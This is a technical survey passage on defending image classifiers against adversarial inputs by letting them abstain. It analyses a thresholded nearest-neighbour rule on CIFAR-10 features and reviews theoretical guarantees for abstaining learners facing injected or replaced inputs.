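Balcan and colleagues' bound for unevenly distributed attack directions grows in proportion to κ, the highest density of those directions. With a base error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, the bound therefore stays below 1, up to constants, until the directions are about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as concentrated as uniform. The theorem does not cover feature steering, because feature steering has no finite κ.

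In 512 dimensions, a slight stretch of the features can push the density above the limit of 5 × 10¹⁸. Suppose a network turns a random pixel change into a random movement of the features, but stretches one feature direction by a factor a relative to the other 511. The highest density is then a⁵¹¹ times the uniform one. This exceeds 5 × 10¹⁸ at a = 1.09, so a 9% stretch in one direction is enough to void the guarantee.

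The defence itself still works under much more stretching than that. If the stretched direction points straight at a wrong-class training point at distance r, and τ = 0.9r, the chance that a random attack passes within τ of that point is still below 10⁻²⁰ at a = 1.09. It reaches 1% when a is about 4, and 50% when a is about 16. The guarantee lapses so early because κ depends only on the single most likely direction, and the guarantee allows for the possibility that wrong-class training points might lie in that direction.

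An infinite κ doesn't always mean the defence fails, either. If every attack stays within the same k dimensions of feature space but is uniformly random inside them, κ is infinite because those dimensions have no volume in the whole space. Yet the cone argument still works with k in place of n₂, and bounds the error by m(τ/r)^(k−1). With 50,000 training points and τ/r = 0.9, about 148 dimensions are enough to keep the error below 1%.

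The 2026 measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues allow a rough estimate for real networks. They found that a pixel change in the most sensitive direction moves the features 130 to 220 times as far as a change of the same size in a random direction. If the images had 150,528 values, like those for ResNet-50, this implies that between a ninth and a third of the squared movement caused by a random pixel change goes into a single feature direction. In a 512-dimensional feature space with the rest spread evenly over the other directions, the stretch *a* would be about 8 to 16.

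This estimate partly supports the picture of a thin pancake, since most of the movement falls into a few directions. It also rules out uniform randomness by a wide margin. The importance of this depends on whether the stretched directions lead towards training points of other classes, which the measurements do not show. The estimate holds only for changes well below one grey level.

### The measurement that would decide it

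For a real network, the important quantity is how close an attacker can bring the features to a training point of the wrong class, compared with τ. Estimating κ would not measure this, and it would be nearly impossible because no sample of attacks could map densities in 512 dimensions.

One could measure this on any trained network. The defender first sets τ so that the classifier refuses no more than, say, 5% of clean images. An attacker with full access to the network then alters each test image within the permitted pixel change, trying to move its features within τ of a wrong-class training point and closer to that point than to any training point of the right class. The share of images on which the attacker succeeds is the robust error against a real attacker. Repeating the test with attackers who cannot see the network, can change only brightness and rotation, or must stay in a random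 pixel subspace would show which of them behave like the random-subspace adversary.

The face-verification experiment by Massoli and colleagues comes closest to such a test, and the attacker succeeded 92.8% of the time. The result could be different for the CIFAR-10 features that Balcan and colleagues tested against simulated random lines, because the images are small and feature steering sometimes failed on them.

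## Are classes far enough apart in practice? The CIFAR-10 tests

A distance threshold τ works only if the classes are far enough apart, even when attack directions are random. Most clean inputs must have a training point of their own class within τ, while every training point of another class must lie at least slightly further away than τ. Balcan and colleagues tested whether trained features meet these conditions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the network ResNet-18, which has 512 features. They trained the network once with class labels and once without, both times by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of matching examples together and pushes the others apart.

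### The contrastive loss

Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between the features of training images i and j. The loss that training tries to make small is

−(1/m) Σᵢ log [ Σ_(j matches i) e^(−dᵢⱼ²/T) / Σ_(k ≠ i) e^(−dᵢₖ²/T) ],

where T is a positive number, the temperature (here not the number of rounds). Each image j has a weight e^(−dᵢⱼ²/T), which is larger the closer j is to i. The fraction is the share of the total weight that belongs to matching images. Training can raise this share by moving matching images closer or by moving the others away.

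Suppose T = 0.5 and image i has one matching image at distance 1 and one other image. If the other image is at distance 1, the share is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.08 if the other image is at distance 1.5, and to 0.002 at distance 2. At a low temperature, the closest images have nearly all the weight. The loss is therefore close to zero when the nearest matching image is clearly closer than the nearest other image, and large when it is clearly further away. This is why Balcan and colleagues describe it as a smooth form of nearest-neighbour loss.

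In the supervised version, two images match if they have the same label, and T is 0.1. The self-supervised version uses no labels and sets T to 0.5. Its matching images are altered copies of the same photograph, which the training program makes by cropping and flipping it, distorting its colours and sometimes converting it to greyscale. Every other photograph counts as non-matching, even one of the same class. In a random batch of 512 CIFAR-10 photographs, about 51 of the other 511 share a given image's class. Training pushes them all away from that image, so one would expect looser classes.

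Both versions also add a projection head, a small network of width 128, after the features. In SimCLR, the method that the self-supervised set-up follows, the loss acts on the output of this head, and users discard the head after training. The loss therefore shapes the 512 features only indirectly.

After training, Balcan and colleagues compared each test image's distance to the nearest training image of its own class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class, which is the separation r. Its own class was nearer for 84.5% of the test images with self-supervised features and 94.3% with supervised ones. These percentages are the clean accuracy of the plain nearest-neighbour rule, and they give little evidence of whether there is room for a threshold. An image at distance 1.99 from its own class and 2.00 from another counts as a success, but any threshold high enough for the classifier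 to answer on that image would be too high to give a useful bound on robust error.

### An exact attack along a line

For each test image, the attack program draws a random line through the feature vector. It then goes through the training points of other classes. For each such point z, it

1. finds the position on the line closest to z;
2. keeps that position if no training point of the right class is closer to it than z;
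3. otherwise finds the stretch of the line where z is closer than every right-class training point, and takes the position in that stretch closest to z (if there is no such stretch, it goes on to the next training point);
4. reports success if the chosen position is less than τ from z.

If the program fails for every training point, the adversary cannot win on that line. Any winning position must lie within τ of some training point z, in the part of the line where z is closer than every right-class point, and the program has already checked the position there that is closest to z. A weak search therefore cannot make the defence look better than it is. In a subspace of several dimensions, step 3 becomes a convex optimisation problem with up to m constraints.

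The table gives all the results for one random direction. "Wrong" and "refused" are shares of clean test images.

| Rule | Self-supervised: wrong | Refused | Robust error | Supervised: wrong | Refused | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.9% | – | 100.0% | 5.6% | – | 100.0% |
| τ = 3, σ = 0 | 15.4% | 2.2% | 40.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| τ = 3, σ = 2.7 | 7.2% | 12.9% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
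| τ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.1% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 10.6% | 2.8% |
| τ = 2, σ = 0 | 14.3% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
| τ = 2, σ = 1.8 | 10.0% | 29.9% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 22.0% |
| τ = 2, σ = 2 | 2.1% | 49.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The attack always succeeds against the linear classifier, as expected from its flat decision boundary. The nearest-neighbour rule without a threshold (τ infinite) also has a robust accuracy of roughly zero, so the improvement comes from the threshold, not from replacing the linear layer.

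If a clean refusal counts as much as a robust error (c = 1), the best supervised setting is τ = σ = 2, with 4.8% robust error and 3.3% refusals. It labels 92.6% of clean images correctly, slightly below the linear classifier's 94.4%. The best self-supervised setting, τ = 3 and σ = 2.7, has 9.4% robust error and 12.9% refusals, and it labels 79.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 91.1% for the linear classifier. If a refusal counts for less, with c below 0.4, τ = σ = 3 is the better self-supervised setting. It refuses a third of clean images but has a robust error of only 1.2%.

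Supervised features have higher robust error than self-supervised ones in all six settings of the table, although Balcan and colleagues write that they give higher robust accuracy and fewer refusals at a fixed threshold. The table does support the claim about refusals. Comparing the two at equal τ means little, because distances in the two feature spaces have different scales. At τ = 2, the supervised classifier answers every clean image, while the self-supervised one refuses more than a quarter. The supervised features look better when we compare what each can achieve at the same refusal rate.

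### Where the errors come from

The bound for one random line is below 1% wherever τ is at most 0.97r, so test images that meet this condition can contribute at most one percentage point to the measured error. With supervised features, τ = 2 and σ = 0, the other 32 points must come from images that have a wrong-class training point within 2/0.97, or about 2.06, so at least 32% of the test images have one that close. By the same calculation at τ = 3, at least 59% have one within 3.1. The classes in the raw features are therefore not far enough apart for these thresholds, even though the plain nearest-neighbour rule labels 94.3% of clean images correctly.

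In these cases the adversary hardly moves the features closer to the wrong class. A random line in 512 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction of any given training point, so moving along it takes the features away from nearly every training point. But the distances do not all grow at exactly the same rate, so a wrong-class point can become the nearest neighbour if the right-class neighbour was only slightly closer at the start.

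Suppose the nearest right-class point is 1.45 from the test features and the nearest wrong-class point is 1.50 away, at right angles to the first. If we ignore all other training points, then on about 55% of random lines the adversary can move the features closer to the wrong-class point than to the right-class point and within τ = 2 of the wrong-class point. At τ = 3 the adversary can move them further before the classifier abstains, and the share rises to about 76%. With no threshold it is 100%. This could be one reason the robust error in the table rises so steeply between τ = 2 and τ = 3.

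A lower threshold might have helped without removing any outliers. The supervised classifier refused no clean images at τ = 2 with σ = 0, so τ could probably have been somewhat lower before refusals began. But as long as the classifier refused no clean images, its robust error could not have fallen below 5.7%, the share of clean images that the nearest-neighbour rule gets wrong.

### What outlier removal adds

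Deleting training points that lie close to another class greatly reduces the robust error. With supervised features and τ = 2, raising the outlier-removal distance σ from 0 to 2 cuts it from 33.4% to 4.8%. At σ = 2 the classifier mislabels 4.1% of clean images, so the attack adds only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 27.7 at σ = 0.

The theory does not explain this success, because the theorem on outlier removal requires τ to be small compared with σ, and σ is at most τ in all the reported settings. Balcan and colleagues reported values of σ near τ because these tended to give a good trade-off.

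The results are also very sensitive to σ. With supervised features and τ = 2, most of the improvement comes from raising σ from 1.8 to 2, which cuts robust error from 22.0% to 4.8%. At τ = 3, raising σ from 2.7 to 3 cuts robust error from 18.9% to 2.8%, but refusals rise from zero to 10.6%. Many training points of different classes may lie at nearly the same distance from each other, as often happens in high-dimensional spaces, so that a slightly larger σ deletes many more of them. A defender who sets σ a little too low could lose most of the protection. The best settings are also picked from those that Balcan and colleagues tried, based on the same figures they report, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary over repeated training runs.

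Raising σ and τ together can lower both robust error and refusals. With self-supervised features, moving from τ = 2 and σ = 1.8 to τ = 3 and σ = 2.7 reduces robust error from 17.7% to 9.4% and refusals from 29.9% to 12.9%. The larger σ removes more of the dangerous training points, and the larger τ lets the classifier use the remaining points to answer more clean images.

For the self-supervised features, the threshold alone can refuse many clean images that the classifier would label correctly. Without outlier removal, the classifier answers 71.3% of clean images at τ = 2 and gets a fifth of them wrong. Raising τ to 3 adds answers for another 26.5% of the images, and only about 4% of these are wrong. The images further from the training data are therefore easier to label correctly, although one would expect them to be harder. Perhaps ambiguous images from several classes cluster in one part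 of the feature space, where every image has close neighbours but many of those neighbours belong to the wrong class. Outlier removal would remove the training images in such a region, which fits the fall in clean errors from 15.4% to 1.1% at τ = 3 and the large rise in refusals that comes with it.

### Adversaries with more dimensions

All these results are for an adversary limited to a one-dimensional subspace. When Balcan and colleagues presented the work in November 2024, they mentioned no larger subspace on their slide about real data. The exact attack requires a lot of computation in a subspace of many dimensions. For that case, they also describe an efficient approximate attack, but it can miss ways for the adversary to win, so figures obtained with it may overstate the robustness of the defence.

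The exact robust error for one line is a lower limit on the true robust error for larger subspaces. A random subspace of 200 dimensions, for example, contains a random line, and an adversary who can succeed by moving along that line can make the same move within the subspace. The true robust error must therefore be close to 100% for the plain nearest-neighbour rule in every larger subspace, and at least about 4.8% for the supervised classifier with τ = σ = 2.

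How much higher the bound would be depends on the wrong-class training points somewhat beyond the threshold. At τ = 2, the bound stays at 1% only if all of these points are more than about 2.1 from the test features when the adversary has one dimension, 2.5 when it has 100, and 3.0 when it has 200. In the raw supervised features, most test images had a wrong-class training point within 3.1. Outlier removal deletes some of these points, but with σ = 2 it can leave training points of different classes only 2 apart.

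### Other networks, and the step to pixels

One can check whether a newer feature map keeps the classes far enough apart without simulating an attack. For an attack along a single random line, it is enough to count the clean test images that have a wrong-class training point within τ or slightly beyond it. This count is usually higher than the robust error, because a closer right-class neighbour often protects the image, but it is quick to compute from stored features.

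More features make the required gap smaller. With ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the bound for one random line stays below 1% as long as τ is at most 0.99r, so the larger training set is not an obstacle in itself. But the classes may not be far enough apart, because ImageNet has a thousand of them, including many breeds of dog, while CIFAR-10 has ten broad ones such as "ship" and "frog".

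In all of these tests, Balcan and colleagues altered the features of ordinary photographs directly, without checking whether any altered photograph would have the new features. SPADE's tests did alter pixels, and there catching 95% of fairly weak attacks meant refusing about half of clean CIFAR-10 images. For the classifier with 4.8% robust error against random lines, we can infer from the table only that robust error against pixel attacks would be at least 4.1%, because the classifier already mislabels 4.1% of unaltered images.

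## Can abstention be guaranteed without assuming how the attack moves?

The nearest-neighbour guarantee assumes that an attack's directions are random, but an attacker with full access to a network can often steer its features. Other researchers have proved guarantees for abstaining learners that let the adversary submit any input. These guarantees instead assume that one fixed rule, from a family the learner knows, labels every input correctly, including the adversary's.

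These guarantees depend on how rich the family is, as measured by its VC dimension d (earlier, d was the doubling dimension). This is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Threshold rules on a line, which label everything from some point upwards positive, have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label but can't make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Half-planes, which label one side of a straight line positive, have d = 3, and linear classifiers on 512 features have d = 513.

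### Arbitrary test inputs that the learner sees in advance

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow an adversary who knows the training data and the trained classifier to replace any number of test inputs with any others. The learner then sees the whole altered test set, without labels, before it decides which inputs to refuse.

The guarantee requires that the learner can refuse to answer and can see the whole test set before deciding which inputs to refuse. If all the training inputs are the same photograph, the learner cannot know the labels of other photographs, so it must be able to refuse. If a classifier fixes its refusals in advance and answers even one input wrongly, the adversary can fill the test set with copies of that input. Each copy looks normal by itself, so the attack can be detected only by looking at the test set as a whole.

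The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the m labelled training examples.
2. Search the family for a rule g that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet refused.
3. If such a rule exists, refuse every input on which g and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let h answer the remaining inputs.

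If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still answers, the true rule would qualify as g and the algorithm would continue. When it stops, the error rate on the altered test set is therefore at most ε. The algorithm rarely refuses unaltered test inputs, because it never refuses a training input and both come from the same distribution. Each repetition refuses more than a share ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε repetitions.

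With m test inputs and a suitable ε, the error rate and the clean abstention rate are each at most

√(2d · log₂(2m) / m) + log₂(1/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this is 4.5% for half-planes but 58% for linear classifiers on 512 features, which would need about 300 million examples to bring it down to 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithms and constants, no learner can improve on √(d/m) for every family. Without an adversary, the error of ordinary learning is of the order of d/m.

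If the data are noisy, so that even the best rule in the family errs on a fraction η of the training and test data, no learner can always keep both rates below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that limit is about 3.5%.

Step 2 amounts to an ordinary training problem. The learner gives each training input h's label and a weight of m + 1, gives each remaining test input the opposite of h's label and a weight of 1, and looks for the rule with the smallest weighted error. Rejectron therefore needs at most 1/ε additional training runs. However, usually no rule fits the artificial labels perfectly, and finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on such data is NP-hard in general.

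In their experiments on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler method. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and refuses inputs that look typical of the test set. For each of eight letters, the adversary found one misclassified image and added 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. With a suitable cut-off, the simpler method made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, refused 21% of ordinary letters and only about 27% of the copies.

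### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input before they see the next. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study this case over T rounds. In each round,

1. the adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets nature draw one from a fixed distribution;
2. the learner answers or abstains, without knowing where the input came from;
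3. the learner sees the true label.

Every wrong answer counts as an error. A refusal counts only if nature drew the input, so refusing an injected input is free.

Threshold rules show how much abstention can help. After some rounds, the learner knows that the threshold lies between the highest negative input and the lowest positive one. If the learner must always answer, an adversary who always injects an input from this gap can force errors in a constant share of all rounds. A learner that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake. Among n inputs drawn by nature, only the nearest one on each side of the threshold can lie in the gap left by the others, so the chance of refusing the n-th is at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so they cannot raise this chance. Over a million rounds, the expected number of clean refusals is at most about 28.

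For slightly richer families, this policy of answering only when certain fails. Suppose the positive inputs form a single interval and the learner has seen only negative ones. A short interval could still fit between any two of them, so the learner would abstain on every new input.

Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner risk an answer when it would learn a lot from a mistake. They first assume that it knows nature's distribution, so it can calculate ρₖ, the chance that the rules consistent with all labels so far can label k fresh random inputs in every possible way. Starting with k = d, the learner calculates what ρₖ would become if the new input were positive and if it were negative. It abstains if both values are at least 60% of the current one. Otherwise it gives the label that leaves ρₖ larger, so a mistake reduces ρₖ by more than 40%. When ρₖ falls to T⁻ᵏ, the learner moves on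 to k − 1. Once ρ₁ falls to 1/T, it answers only where all remaining rules agree.

The learner refuses a clean input (one drawn by nature) with probability at most 5ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ, which the schedule keeps below 5/T. In total, it makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and refuses at most 6d clean inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects. For half-planes and a million rounds, that is between 100 and 200 mistakes and at most 18 clean inputs refused.

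### The cost of not knowing the distribution

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can rely only on past inputs, and the adversary may have chosen most of them. For families of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues give a method that makes at most 2√(T log T) expected mistakes and √(T log T) expected refusals on clean inputs over T rounds. For a million rounds, these bounds are about 7,400 and 3,700. A similar method works for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes.

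Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that some families of VC dimension 1 force a total of the order of √T. In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a large tree, and only the nodes on one hidden path from the root are positive. The adversary divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block shows random children of one node on the path, and only one of that node's roughly 1,000 children is also on the path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are genuine random draws, and the adversary imitates such draws in the other 999.

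If the learner refuses an input, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was drawn from the distribution, in which case the refusal counts against it. Until the positive child appears, answering "negative" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. In more than a third of the blocks, that child never appears, so wrong answers and counted refusals total at least several hundred. A learner that knew the distribution could recognise the genuine block and refuse everything else.

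*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extends this to unequal trade-offs between mistakes and refusals. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner, over T rounds, to average either at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 refusals on clean inputs. For example, over a million rounds, a learner that guarantees an average of fewer than three mistakes cannot also guarantee an average of fewer than 5,000 such refusals.

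For half-planes, Edelman and Goel obtained a total of the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Their learner keeps a score of the uncertainty about past inputs, and answers only if a mistake would lower the score by a set amount. Such a score exists when a little information about some points fixes the label of another:

- *Inference dimension* is the smallest k such that, among any k points, the labels of k − 1 of them and their order from the negative to the positive side always fix the label of the remaining one, for some choice of that one. It is 5 for half-planes and gives a total of T^(1−1/5).
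- *Certificate dimension* k requires only a short note about k − 1 points, together with the labels of a larger set, to fix the label of one more. For half-planes, it is enough to note which of two points lies further towards the positive side. The dimension is therefore 3, and the total is T^(1−1/3).

Over a million rounds, these totals are about 63,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Edelman and Goel contrast their result with earlier work in which an attacker adds correctly labelled training points to cause an error on one chosen test point. Without abstention, no learner can reliably withstand that attack on half-planes. But the two settings also count errors differently. In the sequential setting, an adversary who injects thousands of inputs to cause one error barely raises the total.

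Yu and Blanchard give a guarantee for every family of classifiers with finite VC dimension, provided the adversary chooses all its injected inputs in advance. Over T rounds, the learner makes about T^(3/4) mistakes and abstains about as often. For linear classifiers, they also allow an adversary who reacts to the learner. Their method runs a separate learner for each guess about which past inputs nature drew, then combines the results. It can't be run in practice as described, because there are more than 10³⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose just 1,000 rounds out of a million.

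### Noisy and arbitrary labels

All these results assume that every label is correct. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects some inaccuracies in the proofs of Goel and colleagues and takes a first step towards handling noisy labels. It analyses threshold rules when each label has a fixed probability of being flipped. Because any single label may be wrong, the learner can no longer narrow the gap after every label and must decide when the evidence is strong enough to do so.

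*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption about labels. The adversary may choose every label, and the paper compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best fixed rule in the family.

The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules with other rules between them. Suppose the past inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Every rule with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 lies between the rules "positive from 0.5 upwards" and "positive above 0.2". An expert based on this pair answers where the two rules agree and abstains between 0.2 and 0.5. It never makes more mistakes than any rule inside the bracket, because it either gives the same answer as that rule or abstains.

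The learner divides the T rounds into blocks and abstains on every input in the first. At the start of each later block, it builds brackets whose two rules agree on all past inputs. It then chooses among the experts at random, giving less weight to those that have made mistakes. Injected inputs don't harm the brackets, and the learner never has to guess which inputs were genuine. Two rules that agree on the entire history also agree on the genuine inputs in it, so they rarely disagree on a new genuine input.

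For linear classifiers in any fixed number of dimensions, the excess mistakes and the clean refusals both grow as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If some linear classifier labels everything correctly, both fall to √T, which improves on Edelman and Goel's result for half-planes. Montasser also covers neural networks built from threshold units, and a version in which the learner sees a label only after answering.

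The hidden factors are large when the feature space has many dimensions. With 512 features and a million rounds, one term in the bound on refusals is about 300 million even if its constant is 1. That is more than the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative. The bound on the number of brackets is about 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ if the unknown constant in its exponent is also 1.

### Corrupted samples in hypothesis testing

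Abstention also helps when the decision concerns a whole sample. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025), a detector must decide which of two known distributions produced n observations, some of which an adversary may have replaced. The paper covers three cases: each observation is independently open to replacement with some probability, a fixed number are chosen at random, or the adversary chooses which ones. Abstaining counts as an error only when the adversary is absent.

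The detector compares the frequencies in the sample with each distribution. It answers if the frequencies are close enough to one distribution and otherwise abstains, much like a classifier with a distance threshold. Managoli and colleagues calculate how fast the error probabilities shrink as the sample size n grows, and how that rate depends on the size of the two regions in which the detector answers.

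Suppose one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 70%, and an adversary may change any 300 of 1,000 tosses. Typical samples contain about 300 or 700 heads, and the adversary can change either count to 500, so a detector that must name the coin will be wrong about one of them. A detector that answers only for 250–350 or 650–750 heads abstains on about one clean sample in 2,000, and the adversary can make it wrong on only about one in 3,000. A detector that always answers fails once the adversary can change about 200 tosses, while this one withstands nearly 350. In very large samples, these limits approach 20% and 40% of the tosses, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's reduction.

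### Comparison with the nearest-neighbour rule

| | Nearest neighbours with a threshold | Goldwasser and colleagues | Goel and colleagues and later work | Managoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may do | Move features any distance in a random subspace | Replace any test inputs | Inject any inputs | Replace a limited share of observations |
| What the learner knows | Labelled training points | Labelled training points and the unlabelled test set | Past inputs and labels, and in one case the distribution | Both candidate distributions |
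| Free refusals | Attacked inputs | Replaced inputs | Injected inputs | Any sample, if the adversary is present |
| Can the rule be run? | Yes | Only with an exact training program, though a simpler version runs | Yes for thresholds and rectangles, not for the most general methods | Yes |

The gap between learners that can abstain and those that can't is largest for arbitrary test inputs and injected inputs. An adversary can make every input one that the training data give no information about, so a learner that must answer can only guess. Tramèr's reduction doesn't close this gap, because it searches for a nearby original input, and an injected input may not have one.

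As with the distance threshold, an attacker who only wants refusals can still force them in the newer settings.

The assumption about labels makes it hard to use the newer guarantees in feature space. Suppose an attacker moves a cat's features to a point where a dog's could also lie. No rule based on features alone can label both correctly, so the results that require a correct rule do not apply. Montasser's result does apply, but it allows the learner as many mistakes as the best rule makes, plus the excess. The random-subspace model avoids this problem because the true label stays with the original input wherever its features move.

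To use the other guarantees against attacks on photographs, a defender would need a family of rules on pixels that includes one that labels every altered photograph correctly. Such a family would probably have a very large VC dimension, and the number of examples needed grows with that dimension.
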